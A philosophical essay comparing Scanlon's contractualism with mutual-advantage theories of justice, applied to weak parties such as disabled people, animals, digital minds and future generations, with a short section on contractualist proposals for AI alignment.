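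Weidinger and colleagues offer some evidence about whether people keep to a rule chosen behind the veil once they know their position. After the harvest, they assigned each participant a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another round. In the larger text-based study, some participants had chosen to help the worst-off and would now gain by switching. Within this group, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their rule, compared with 30% of the others. People who had chosen the largest harvest were no more likely to keep to that rule if they had chosen it behind the veil. However, the second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping to their rule, whereas A would give up nearly half of what it could have.

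Gabriel distinguished choosing principles from giving them authority. He suggested that a vote could make principles for AI binding in a way that a thought experiment cannot, because people would actually have endorsed them. But a vote gets its authority from those who can take part, and C could take part only through a trustee.

Real ignorance might influence people more than imagined ignorance. If A and B had to settle terms before either knew which would be stronger, both would have the selfish reason for insurance that Brennan and Buchanan described. But that reason covers only positions they think they might actually occupy. People negotiating over the long-term future may be unsure whether their own country or company will come out ahead, but none of them expects to become a hen. Their uncertainty would therefore push them towards a split of 50, 50 and 0 rather than equal thirds.

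## Principles no one could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon, from whom Barry borrowed the wish to justify oneself to others, proposed a test that protects C without relying on bargaining power or on a veil of ignorance that hides from people who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the formula from his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement" would disallow it. An act can be wrong even if nobody complains, because the test is whether someone would have good enough reason to, so C's silence makes no difference.

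In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets having called this view contractualism. The name suggests that morality rests on an agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles.

To apply the test, one lists the principles that might govern a situation, finds the strongest objection any single person would have to each, and compares these objections. An objection fails if every alternative principle would give someone else a stronger one. People may object only to what a principle would mean for them, so they can't combine their complaints or argue that a principle makes the world as a whole worse.

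But their objections need not be about welfare. Suppose a lawn will survive as long as nine people in ten keep off it. Someone could object to a rule that lets only members of a privileged race walk on the grass, even if the alternative is that nobody may.

### Applying the test to A, B and C

Suppose the choice is between the bargain, which gives A, B and C 65, 35 and 0 units, and equal shares of 33.3. A objects to equal shares because A would lose 31.7 units. C objects to the bargain because C would lose 33.3 and have nothing left. These losses are almost the same size, and A's would be larger if the bargain gave A 70 units. C's objection is stronger because A would still have as much as anyone else under equal shares, while C might not survive under the bargain. Scanlon is inclined to agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that a person's reason for wanting a benefit can be stronger if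 she would be badly off without it.

The choice is harder if the division that needed C's consent is also available. The table shows how much each party would lose under each division, compared with the one that suits it best.

| Shares of A, B and C | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65, 35, 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 56.7, 26.7, 16.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
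| 33.3 each | 31.7 | 1.7 | 0 | 31.7 |

Someone who measured objections only by losses would choose the middle division. C can reply that it would then have 16.7 units, while A gets at least twice that under all three divisions. C can also object, as with the lawn, that it would get less only because A and B could manage without it. These replies favour equal shares, but weighing them requires judgment. Scanlon gives no formula for the strength of a reason and accepts that some moral questions may have no definite answer.

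A has a better case if it produced 40 of the units itself. Scanlon counts the general effects of living under a principle, including security, the confidence that others will leave certain parts of one's life alone. A could argue that everyone has reason to want such security for what they make. But it can't simply cite its property rights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a contractualist has to justify property rights too, and people who miss out will reject a system that distributes them very unequally. A's argument therefore supports a rule that lets producers keep much of what they make, but not one that leaves C with nothing.

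### Why leverage gives no ground for rejection

In a bargain, A can demand more because it would still have 40 units if talks failed. Having that fallback isn't a burden imposed by any principle, so it gives A no objection. As in Barry's theory, anyone who objects must be looking for terms that others with the same aim could accept, so A has to weigh C's reasons for wanting a share, whether or not C can help or harm A.

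Scanlon calls this kind of justification "interactive" and contrasts it with the kind that Gauthier and the political philosopher Gerald Gaus use. Gaus held that everyone must have reason, by their own standards, to prefer a moral rule to having no rule on the matter. Other people's needs then count for a person A only if A happens to care about them or those people are likely to do something that affects A. A single person who thought the needy undeserving could block any duty to help them. Gaus believed that respect for persons requires this kind of justification, but Scanlon asks what respect it involves for people whose needs others dismiss.

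A may still ask why it should care. Scanlon answers that living with others on terms that take everyone's reasons into account is appealing, and he doesn't see how one can go deeper than that. He adds that people usually ask "Why be moral?" only about those who have to give something up. We should also ask whether those who would go without have sufficient reason to accept that. If A keeps 65 units, C needs a reason to accept getting nothing, and C's weakness is not such a reason.

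The test could require the strong to give up a great deal. Parfit imagined that Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. He thought Scanlon's view required Grey to give it. Scanlon replies that we have to consider the general effects of such a requirement. If people had to give up organs whenever someone else would benefit more, White might soon have to pass the organ on to another patient, so White would gain less from the rule than it seems. This reply works because anyone might be either a donor or a recipient. It gives A less protection if C will always need help and never be able to give any.

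### Many small claims against one large one

Since people can object only on their own behalf, many small losses can't add up to outweigh a large one. In one of Scanlon's examples, millions of viewers can watch a televised sporting event without interruption only if an innocent person suffers electric shocks. No viewer's disappointment is as serious as the shocks, however many viewers there are.

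This ban on adding up complaints causes trouble when everyone faces the same loss. The philosopher John Taurek imagined a lifeguard who can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers both, with five swimmers on one and a single swimmer on the other. All six have the same objection to drowning, so it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin. Some contractualists reply that each of the five can object to the coin toss. They argue that a toss would be right with one swimmer on each rock, so using one here treats the other four as if they weren't there. That would let numbers break a tie but not outweigh a stronger complaint.

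Parfit gave another case in which there is no tie to break. Blue and a million other people will each live to 30 if we do nothing. We could let Blue live to 70 and leave the others at 30, or we could let everyone live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years if we chose the second policy, and nobody else would lose more than five if we chose the first, so the ban favours the first. Parfit thought it clearly wrong to favour that policy, under which people would live almost five million fewer years in total.

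The ban can also work against powerless parties when there are many of them. In the earlier example with 98 digital minds, an equal division gives each party one unit. A would lose 64 units compared with the bargain, while each digital mind would gain only one. If we measure complaints by losses, A has the strongest complaint, even if value grows with the square root of the units. The digital minds can win only if having nothing gives each of them a complaint stronger than A's.

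Parfit proposed letting people add up their complaints and giving stronger claims to those who are worse off. That would help both the million people and the digital minds. But it would also bring the theory close to rule consequentialism, the view that the right rules are those with the best results overall, and many people adopt contractualism because they reject that view. Scanlon also objects that a theory without these restrictions would be much more demanding.

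### Risks judged before and after the outcome

Decisions about the far future usually change people's chances only slightly, and contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint about a risk. Curran illustrates the disagreement in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* with a disease that will kill exactly one person in a group of a million. A pill would protect everyone but make them nauseous, and each person would rather run the risk than take it. If complaints are judged ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome, everyone has a complaint against the pill. If they are judged ex post, by what will actually happen to people, the person who would die without the pill has a complaint against doing nothing that outweighs anyone's complaint about nausea.

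In another of Curran's cases, there is enough money either to cure Arthur, who will otherwise die, or to protect 100 million people who each have a 0.005% chance of dying. Protecting the group would save 5,000 lives on average. Ex ante, Arthur's complaint is far stronger than that of anyone in the group. Ex post, the answer depends on whether the risks are independent. If they are, we can expect about 5,000 people to die without protection, and we should probably save the greater number. But if the disease will kill either everyone in the group or no one, there is only a 0.005% chance that anyone in it will die. Curran therefore discounts each person's complaint by 99.995%, and Arthur's is again the strongest.

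Asteroid strikes and the loss of control over AI would also affect nearly everyone or nobody. Curran concludes that, under either way of judging them, the complaints of far-future people are usually too weak to compete with urgent present needs.

The same reasoning seems to forbid a government from protecting a city of ten million people from a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting, if the money could save one patient instead. Curran answers that governments can justify a whole programme of disaster protection, because over many projects they can expect to save lives. With 2,000 such cities and independent risks, the chance of at least one eruption would be about 63%. But then whether protection is justified depends on how we group decisions. Advocates for the far future could group every effort against catastrophe into one programme, though that would help their case only if the programme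 as a whole were likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Each way of judging also has problems in ordinary life. If we judge ex post, a pedestrian who dies in an accident that was nobody's fault has a stronger objection to driving than anyone has to a ban on it. The ex ante view allows driving, but *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope (2012)* presents this as one side of a dilemma, because it becomes unclear how contractualism differs from adding up costs and benefits. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also can't explain why victims of risky practices should receive compensation. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they face.

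Even the ex ante view gives some protection to people who bear a risk and get nothing in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants none of the benefits of air travel. He could object to flying, though one reply is that he benefits from a more general freedom to pursue one's own way of life. If A and B's projects in space put C at risk, that reply would help them only if C had enough resources to use such a freedom.

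### Complaints from people who would not otherwise exist

Curran assumes that future people can complain about their welfare just as present people can. Parfit's non-identity problem casts doubt on this. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so a decision that changes when people have children, or with whom, also changes who is born. In *What We Owe to Future People*, Finneron-Burns (2015) explains that an action cannot harm someone by causing her to exist with a terrible life that is still barely worth living, since she would not otherwise have existed.

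Suppose the present generation can leave its successors either 10 or 20 units each, and different people will be born depending on which it chooses. If it leaves 10, nobody who is born can say that she would otherwise have had 20. The people who would have had 20 never exist, so they can't complain either.

One reply uses Scanlon's idea of generic reasons. We assess a principle by what people in a certain position generally have reason to want, not by the aims of particular individuals. Whichever policy the present generation chooses, some people will come after it, and anyone in that position has reason to want more than 10 units. We can therefore compare the two policies from that position without knowing who will occupy it. Finneron-Burns argues that contractualism avoids the non-identity problem.

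A complaint is supposed to belong to someone, but the person with 10 units may be glad that the present generation chose as it did, because she owes her life to that choice. Rahul Kumar argued that she can still complain of a lack of respect, because people ignored the interests of whoever would be in her position. This is plausible, but her complaint may be weaker than one about losing 10 units. Parfit preferred to appeal to the impartial reasons that existing people have to care how well future people fare. This solves the problem but gives up the rule that people may object only on their own behalf.

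Generic reasons help less when the choice also affects how many people will exist. They don't help at all if a policy leads to human extinction, because there is then no future person in whose position we could imagine ourselves. Finneron-Burns accepts that extinction might be bad but says it would not be an injustice, because there would be nobody to whom it was unjust.

### Whether "reasonable" presupposes the answer

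Critics charge that Scanlon's test is circular. If people may reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, we must know which acts are wrong before we can use the test. The standard reply is that an objection must describe something that would happen to the person who makes it, so "because it is wrong" is not allowed. We find out whether an act is wrong only by comparing such objections.

Scanlon adds that "reasonable" means what someone has sufficient reason to do or believe, given a certain range of considerations. The word is not itself moral, since someone who refuses to believe clear evidence is unreasonable but not necessarily immoral. The moral content of the test comes from the choice of considerations. Everyone's personal reasons count, and similar reasons count equally, whoever has them. Scanlon agrees that these conditions can be called moral but denies that this makes his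 argument circular, because he defends them as part of an appealing way to live with others, without claiming that people have a right to such treatment.

This answers the charge of circularity. But a utilitarian could still say it is unreasonable to reject a burden that does more good overall, and A could say it is unreasonable for C to expect a share of what it did nothing to produce. Scanlon can reject both claims only because he, like Barry, has already decided which reasons count and how much.

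### Contractualism in AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. Some alignment researchers have turned to contractualism because people's values conflict. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the common aim of satisfying everyone's combined preferences. They propose that each AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as that of an assistant, and that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. They hope such standards would promote mutual benefit and limit harm even though people want different things.

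If C counts as a stakeholder, it has a veto, but a veto doesn't make up for a weak starting point. The proposal is therefore impartial only if the stakeholders also negotiate from a fair position.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is closer to mutual advantage, despite the word "contractualism" in its title. It describes a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents freely join because each expects to do better than with its best outside option. One way it formalizes this is with the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's gains over a baseline without cooperation. Working out the ideal agreement often takes too many resources, so an AI system would choose between quicker methods, such as following a rule, and slower ones, such as simulating a negotiation.

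They tested this on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In half the cases, the agent had to break a rule to get the best result for everyone. Models that simulated a negotiation gave the intended answer almost every time, while models that reasoned from rules often failed on these harder cases. But the researchers chose the intended answers by asking what would benefit everyone, so the experiment shows that models can apply this standard but doesn't test whether it is right.

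The Nash product in Levine and colleagues' proposal covers every affected agent, so it includes C, and a designer can build this into a system without giving A and B a motive to accept it. The baseline, however, favours A. Levine and colleagues rule out agreements that involve coercion, but not a baseline that resulted from earlier coercion. They mention Scanlon's test in a footnote as another possible aim. Under that test, C could object that its share is smaller only because it started with nothing.

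## Whether bargainers have reason to include disabled people and animals

Under Scanlon's test, C's needs count whether or not C can do anything for A and B, whereas under a theory of mutual advantage they count only if A and B gain something by including C. Some severely disabled people and most animals are in much the same position as C, which is why many philosophers reject mutual advantage as a theory of justice.

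### The exclusion objection

The argument goes back to Hume's claim that we would owe no justice to creatures too weak to resist us. Gauthier accepted the same result for real cases, writing that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality" (quoted in Sugden 2019, *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*).

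The usual names for the two views come from Allen Buchanan's *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). Justice as reciprocity gives rights only to those who can contribute to cooperation, while subject-centred justice bases at least some rights on other features of a person, such as needs. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), a book about disability, nationality and species membership, Martha Nussbaum objected that contract theories confuse who chooses the principles with whom the principles are for. People who negotiate terms must be able to reason and bargain, but it doesn't follow that they should make terms only for one another.

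The objection can be put in five steps:

1. On the mutual-advantage view, the parties to a bargain owe a share only to those whose inclusion leaves the others better off than leaving them out would.
2. Including some severely disabled people, and most animals, leaves the others worse off.
3. So on this view the parties owe them no share.
4. But justice does require a share for at least some of them, because nobody loses a claim to justice merely by being weak.
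5. So the mutual-advantage view is mistaken about justice.

Gauthier denied that justice requires a share for disabled people and animals. Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who also defends mutual advantage, agrees with the critics that a theory with this result would be "no proper account of justice at all", but he denies that mutual advantage must lead to it.

### Being useful and being dangerous

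Bargainers can have reason to include people who produce something or who could do damage. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) distinguishes these two reasons. A musician who stops practising so that his neighbour can play gives her something of value, though he produces nothing. Someone who could never have disturbed her can't offer her this benefit.

Suppose C still produces nothing but could spoil 12 of the 100 units that A and B secure together. The Shapley value then gives A 63 units, B 33 and C 4. C's needs are the same as before, and C receives a share only because of the damage C could do. Binmore's theory must count this threat but Gauthier's proviso excludes it, so a disabled person who can do harm but produces nothing has some leverage only in Binmore's theory.

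Being useful gives a party bargaining power only if it can withhold its help. An ox adds a great deal to a harvest, but the farmer can make it pull the plough without its agreement. Peter Vallentyne summarised Gauthier as holding that animals, children, severely disabled people and future generations offer able adults nothing beyond what those adults can get unilaterally.

The objection also applies to people who can contribute something. Eriksson points out that the others care whether a person adds more than he takes out. If someone adds 5 units to the common stock but needs 12 to stay alive, the others lose 7 by supporting him.

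### What a single example can prove

In *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Van Schoelandt (2022) separately examines three versions of the exclusion objection: that a system of mutual advantage can never protect vulnerable people, that nothing guarantees it will, and that it probably won't.

One example of a mutually advantageous system that protects vulnerable people refutes the claim that no such system is possible, but it doesn't show that protection is guaranteed or likely. Van Schoelandt concedes that a mutual-advantage theorist can't guarantee protection, and thinks the theorist must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. How likely protection is depends on circumstances, such as what enables people to cooperate, and he recommends more research on these.

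### Vanderschraaf's game

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) argued that critics assume a "Contribution Requirement", under which only those who add to the surplus may share in it. He gave an example of a mutual-advantage society without this requirement, where people are asked to contribute only if they can, and developed it in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019).

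His example is a game that people play over many rounds, without knowing which will be the last. In each round, every member becomes a provider, an active recipient or an inactive recipient at random, and each provider is paired with a random recipient. The provider produces a good and decides what share to offer. An active recipient can accept the offer or refuse it, and refusing destroys the whole good. An inactive recipient, like someone too ill to move, can do nothing, so the provider can keep everything.

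The members protect inactive recipients by keeping track of how people have behaved. Everyone starts innocent, and a provider becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half. Providers give half to innocent partners and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients accept whatever an innocent provider offers and refuse every offer from a guilty one. Later partners can therefore punish a provider who ignores a sick person, even though the sick person can't.

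Suppose each member is a provider half the time, an active recipient 30% of the time and an inactive recipient 20% of the time. Suppose a share is worth its square root, so the whole good is worth 1 and half of it is worth 0.707. If providers share equally with everyone, each member gets a share worth 0.707 in every round, whatever their role.

If providers share only with active recipients, a provider has an active partner in 60% of cases and keeps half, and has an inactive partner in the other 40% and keeps everything. The average for a provider is 0.824. Over all three roles, a member's average is

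0.5 × 0.824 + 0.3 × 0.707 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.624

Every member therefore does better in the long run if providers also share with people who can't retaliate, because the sharing acts as insurance. If value were linear, both rules would give an average of 0.5, and nobody would have a selfish reason to prefer either.

A provider with an inactive partner can still gain 0.293 by keeping everything. From then on he is guilty, so he benefits only when he is again a provider with an inactive partner. His average falls from 0.707 to 0.2. Sharing is better for him if he values the next round at more than about 37% of the present one.

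The role frequencies here are only an illustration, but the values fit a result that Eriksson reports from *Strategic Justice*. Vanderschraaf found that a member who always has an inactive partner when he is a provider still gains from a rule of sharing with everyone, if he is inactive himself more than 29.29% of the time. With square-root value, the threshold for someone who is never an active recipient is also 29.29% (1 − √½).

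### When providers can tell who will never provide

Everyone in this example is sometimes a provider. Eriksson objects that the reason to share disappears once providers can identify people who will never be providers. Suppose 10 people in every 100 are permanently inactive and the other 90 take turns in the remaining roles. Each round still has 50 providers, 30 active recipients and 20 inactive ones, but only 10 of the inactive recipients will recover.

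| Providers share half with | Average for the 90 who sometimes provide | Average for the 10 who never do |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Everyone except the permanently inactive | 0.740 | 0 |
| Active recipients only | 0.694 | 0 |

If nobody could tell a permanent disability from a temporary illness, the 90 could share either with everyone or only with active recipients, and they would do better to share with everyone. But Eriksson thinks it is usually easy to tell. The 90 would then keep their insurance against illness and injury, and would include most children, who will be providers one day. They would leave out people with severe disabilities from birth.

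Vanderschraaf's rule is still stable in this case, because any provider who broke it alone would suffer for it. It resembles the custom in which A and B each punish the other for withholding C's share. Eriksson objects that suitable punishments can lead self-interested people to sustain almost any conduct, and that Vanderschraaf gives them no reason to set up punishments that leave them with 0.707 instead of 0.740. UC Merced, Vanderschraaf's university, describes the book as explaining why justice requires protection for the most vulnerable. According to Eriksson, Vanderschraaf claims only that rational people can agree to share equally, not that they will.

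A defender could reply that a rule is mutually advantageous if everyone does better under it than under no rule. Sharing with everyone passes this test, since the 90 would average 0.556 if every provider kept everything. Eriksson answers that self-interested people wouldn't choose the less profitable of two profitable rules. The defender's reply shows that mutual advantage permits including disabled people. But mutual advantage also permits excluding them, so something else would have to make their exclusion unjust.

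Eriksson also accuses Vanderschraaf of inconsistency. Vanderschraaf had criticised Gauthier, much as Lehning did, for assuming property rights instead of deriving them from the bargain. But Vanderschraaf himself relies on a moral premise when he asks people to contribute only if they can, and the able members have no selfish reason to accept it. The charge seems right, because under his principle people lose their share only by refusing to help when they could, and an impartial theorist could say the same.

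### Whether disabled people contribute after all

Some philosophers have tried to defend the Contribution Requirement by arguing that disabled people meet it. Whether an impairment disables someone depends partly on how other people have built their society. A wheelchair user can work in a building with ramps but not in one with only stairs, and people with limited cognitive abilities could contribute more when most work was physical. Others may contribute a great deal in one field while needing help elsewhere, as the physicist Stephen Hawking did.

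These points count strongly against treating disabled people as a single group with nothing to offer. But the objection remains, because self-interested bargainers would build ramps or pay for rehabilitation only if the extra work they got in return was worth more than the cost. Eriksson adds that some people could not cover the cost of their support however society was organised.

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggested that dependent people add to a society's general level of trust, which benefits everyone. Eriksson replies that people needn't be disabled to be trusting, so this gives the other bargainers little reason to support more trusting people. Another proposal is that disabled people give their carers affection in return for care. That would make a person's survival depend on whether someone found her lovable, and would leave her with little protection against a carer who mistreated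 her.

One could also count obeying the law as a contribution, which almost anyone can make, but bargainers would reward someone for it only if he could do real damage by breaking the law. Matthew Sisson and Michael DeNicolo proposed counting people as contributors if they leave others in peace. This definition includes nearly everyone, but it entitles them only to peace in return, and someone who can't work also needs food and medical care.

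Even if every disabled person did contribute enough, their claims would depend on their contribution. A critic can object that justice requires the same basic concern for everyone in every situation, even when including some people does not benefit the others. Van Schoelandt replies that a guarantee is too much to demand. This is plausible for a guarantee that people will behave justly, which no theory can supply, but the critic wants a guarantee that disabled people have a claim, whatever others then do about it. Barry and Scanlon can give that guarantee because claims in their theories do not depend on usefulness.

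### Duties of humanity

Sugden, who works in Hume's tradition, thinks mutual advantage can explain justice without explaining everything that people owe one another. His model of mutual aid is close to Vanderschraaf's game. In some British working-class communities before the welfare state, workers took up a collection when one of them was too ill to work. In the model, a worker who fails to pay loses his good standing, and the others don't collect for him until he has paid towards someone else's collection. If a few members can fall ill but can never pay, the group can treat them as always in good standing, and it is still in each worker's interest to follow the rule and pay for them.

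Sugden accepts that this rule could last but denies that it is mutually advantageous. Two farmers might silently come to expect each other's help with the harvest, but neither would reach such an understanding with someone who could never help. He thinks people would include vulnerable members for a different reason. Once a group expects everyone who isn't ill to pay, it is a small step to expecting this only of those who can. He also thinks it would be inhumane to shut people out of a vital insurance scheme for not meeting conditions they could never have met.

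In Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, as Sugden reads it, people are morally obliged to do something when others would disapprove if they neglected it. A duty of humanity, such as a father's duty to look after his children, can therefore be as strict as a duty of justice, such as the duty to repay a debt. The two kinds of duty differ in where the feeling of obligation comes from. Hume also thought that a rich man has a moral obligation to give some of what he doesn't need to people in want, and the law of his time required parishes to support the destitute.

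This reply refutes the claim that mutual-advantage theorists must think it permissible to let disabled people starve, but it leaves a disagreement about who holds the claim to support. Van Schoelandt distinguishes receiving the benefits of justice from having the standing to demand them. If A refuses to support C, the people in Hume's account will blame A, but C can't say that A is keeping something that is C's. In a later article in Swedish, Eriksson (2024) reports that many people think justice matters most for those who cannot work, and that it is unjust to leave them dependent on the changing goodwill of others.

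Sugden doubts that it matters whether the duty is one of justice, and it may not matter to a worker deciding whether to pay into the collection. It matters more in a division of resources, where the parties usually settle what belongs to whom before anyone considers giving any away. If C has a claim of justice, C's share is part of the division, but if A and B owe C only a duty of humanity, they divide everything between themselves first and C gets what they later decide to give.

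Rawls's theory has a related difficulty, although it is mostly impartial. He assumed for simplicity that all citizens can cooperate fully throughout their lives, and he set aside severe permanent disabilities. He also said that we should not expect an account of justice to cover all of right and wrong. Cynthia Stark proposed keeping his assumption in the original position but dropping it at the later stage where people design a constitution, so that severely disabled people would have claims there. This remedy is easier to add to Rawls's theory than to Gauthier's, because people in Rawls's theory have a reason to care about justice apart from what they gain by it.

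### Animals

When Vanderschraaf dropped the Contribution Requirement, he noticed that his theory might also require extending the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. He concluded that the real problem for mutual advantage might be that it is "too inclusive". His game allows a rule under which providers must feed hens and punish anyone who doesn't. But the argument from insurance gives people no reason to adopt this rule, because no provider will ever become a hen. Hens are also easy to tell apart from people.

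Vanderschraaf expects communities to limit membership to humans because that boundary is easy to notice. This may be a good prediction, but it doesn't justify the limit, because sex and skin colour are also easy to notice and don't justify excluding anyone.

Many animals are useful and a few are dangerous, but neither quality gives bargainers a reason to include them. A farmer who wants eggs has a reason to give a hen whatever keeps her laying, but she may lay as well in a cage as in a field. A tiger can hurt people, but it can't promise to stay away from a village in return for being left alone, so the villagers have to drive it off, kill it or avoid it.

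Some philosophers have tried to bring animals into a contract by other means. Andrew Cohen (2007) argued that animals can acquire claims through the concern that human parties have for them, and that these claims can be as strict as those between people. One objection is that such claims depend on what the stronger parties happen to care about, so pigs and rats would get much less than dogs.

In *Contractarianism and Animal Rights* (1997), Mark Rowlands argues that choosers behind the veil of ignorance should not know their species, since nobody has earned being born human. Someone who might turn out to be a hen has a selfish reason to object to cages. But the veil removes the bargaining power that humans have, and Rowlands must first decide that animals are among those the choosers might turn out to be. His theory is therefore not contractarian in the sense used here, despite the book's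 title.

Peter Carruthers argued in *The Animals Issue* (1992) that contractors would protect all human beings but not animals. He saw no sharp line between people who can reason well enough to join the agreement and people who can't, so drawing one would invite abuse. This gives self-interested people a reason to protect severely disabled humans, provided they fear that such a line might one day exclude them or someone they love. The line between humans and animals is much clearer, so excluding animals carries less risk of abuse.

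### How likely and how harmful mistakes would have to be

Rawls also thought it would be "unwise in practice to withhold justice" from people who lack the usual moral capacities. A self-interested person should weigh this advice by how likely mistakes are and how much harm they do. Suppose that in the 100-person example, officials always recognise a permanent disability but sometimes mistake a temporary illness for one, so that the patient gets nothing while he is ill. With the values used so far, the 90 providers still do better by excluding the permanently inactive unless officials misjudge more than about 71% of temporary cases.

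That calculation treats going without as worth zero, which is too mild if it means dying. If going without were worth −5 on a scale where the whole good is worth 1, an error rate above about 5% would make sharing with everyone the better rule. Exclusion also gains each provider only about 0.033 a round, so it isn't worthwhile if the effort of investigating people outweighs that gain. Eriksson suggests that this effort may explain why humans evolved a tendency to share without checking who could repay them.

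Evidence about error rates, costs and the harm of exclusion could therefore settle whether self-interested people would probably include disabled people. The same evidence suggests they would probably not include most animals, since nobody risks being mistaken for one. But it could not settle whether disabled people have a claim that doesn't depend on these facts. If diagnosis became free and perfectly accurate, the 90 providers would lose this reason to include the other 10, even though those 10 people would be no different.

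## What bargaining theories can owe to future generations

People born two centuries from now may be as strong and capable as anyone alive today. Unlike hens, or people too ill to work, they will be able to produce things, do damage and keep agreements. But nothing they do can affect the life of anyone who died before they were born. *Justice and Future Generations* quotes Joseph Addison's complaint from 1714 that people are always doing something for posterity, but "I would fain see Posterity do something for ...". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that power can shift between contemporaries, whereas this inequality between present and future people is permanent.

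In *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, Arrhenius (1999) sets out the problem for mutual-advantage theories. The present generation gains nothing by saving for later generations, and later generations cannot threaten it. It seems to follow that rational bargainers should use up resources whenever this benefits them and owe nothing to people in the further future.

Later people may have some power over the dead if, as some philosophers think, a person's interests can outlast her. For example, someone who founds a university may want it to survive her, and later people can close it. She could leave them money in return for keeping it open, but once she is dead they can keep the money and close the university anyway. Like Hobbes's Foole, they could gain by breaking the agreement, and nobody would be left to punish them.

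### What happens if each generation renegotiates

Hobbes expected fair terms because even the weakest can kill the strongest, but the unborn pose no such threat to the living. Weikard argues that Brennan and Buchanan's insurance argument fails too, because nobody needs insurance against being alive in 150 years.

Generations do overlap, so young people can refuse to accept a division their elders made without them. Weikard describes what follows if the two generations then split whatever is left. Suppose there are 100 units of a resource that doesn't grow, each generation lives for two periods, and value grows with the square root of the units used. The grandparents know they will have to give the parents half of what remains, so they use 66.7 units before the parents arrive. The parents get 16.7 of the remaining 33.3. The parents then treat the children the same way, leaving them 2.8.

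More bargaining power doesn't help the parents much. If they could demand 80% of what remained, the grandparents would use 83.3 units first and the parents would get only 13.3. When the parents have no power, the grandparents save the most, 50 units, but keep all of it for their own old age.

### Gauthier's chain of overlapping generations

Gauthier thought that the overlap between generations could do more than this. He wrote that generations do not "march on and off the stage of life in a body", so each person deals with people both older and younger than themselves. Anyone who agrees terms with their elders has to remember that they will need similar terms from younger people, who will need them from people younger still.

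In an example from Arrhenius, your daughter will need your nephew, who isn't born yet, to look after her in old age, and he will do it only if he has £10,000. If you spend that money, your daughter will have to save for her own old age instead of looking after you. If your own care would cost more than £10,000, you are better off saving the money for your nephew, even though you may never meet him.

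This works because your daughter needs something from your nephew, and he can provide it only if you leave him the money. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tests such chains with what he calls a time bomb. Gosseries and Meyer, in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*, describe it as a bomb that explodes only in the hands of a generation its makers never meet. Suppose you save money by storing dangerous waste in a container that will leak after your nephew has died. He has his £10,000, so he looks after your daughter, and she looks after you. Everyone keeps to the terms, and the waste poisons people who could never have withheld anything from you, your daughter or your nephew.

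Gauthier's proviso forbids bettering oneself through an interaction that worsens someone else's situation, but Weikard explains why it may not rule out the container. In Gauthier's example, two people fish in the same river, and the woman upstream dumps waste that reduces the catch of the man downstream. If they have no dealings, she hasn't broken the proviso, because she would gain just as much if he weren't there. If they trade fish for corn, her waste also turns the terms of trade in her favour, and she owes him compensation. Pollution reaches later people in the same way, and they can't send anything back, so the proviso protects them only if trade between overlapping generations counts as dealing with them.

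Weikard also objects that nobody can work out the compensation without first deciding who has a right to the river. The man loses fish if the woman has a right to dump waste, and she loses her cheapest way of getting rid of it if he has a right to clean water. When Gauthier discusses how much each generation should save, he secures a fair result by assuming that all generations bargain from the same starting position, which is what he needed to prove.

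### Passing on what one has received

Perhaps a generation need not get anything back from the people it benefits. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* defends the view that people should provide for later generations because they are in debt to earlier ones. Gosseries (2009) examines this idea and two related ones in *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*.

| Model | What is owed | Reason |
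|---|---|---|
| Descending | Parents owe their children at least as much as they received | The grandparents provided for the parents |
| Ascending | Children owe their parents at least as much as the parents gave | The parents supported the grandparents |
| Double | Parents owe the grandparents at least as much as they received | The grandparents provided for the parents |

Only the descending model requires people to leave anything to their successors. If the grandparents left the parents 20 units, the parents must leave the children at least 20. Barry asked why receiving something should oblige anyone to give something back. According to Gosseries and Meyer, Gosseries answers that parents who use up what the grandparents built are free-riding on the grandparents' work.

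This is a plausible account of why it seems unfair to squander an inheritance, but a self-interested bargainer can ignore it, because the grandparents are dead and can't punish free-riders. It also implies that the parents wrong the grandparents, although the children are the ones who go without. So the descending model may still hold as a moral principle, but mutual advantage gives no reason to follow it.

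It also doesn't explain why the grandparents should leave anything if they received nothing. In a similar objection to Gauthier, quoted in Joseph Heath's *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997), Kevin Sauvé argued that if each generation saves only when earlier generations have saved, nobody will ever start. A generation that inherits little also owes little, so if the parents received 5 units, they can leave the children just 5, however much they have since produced.

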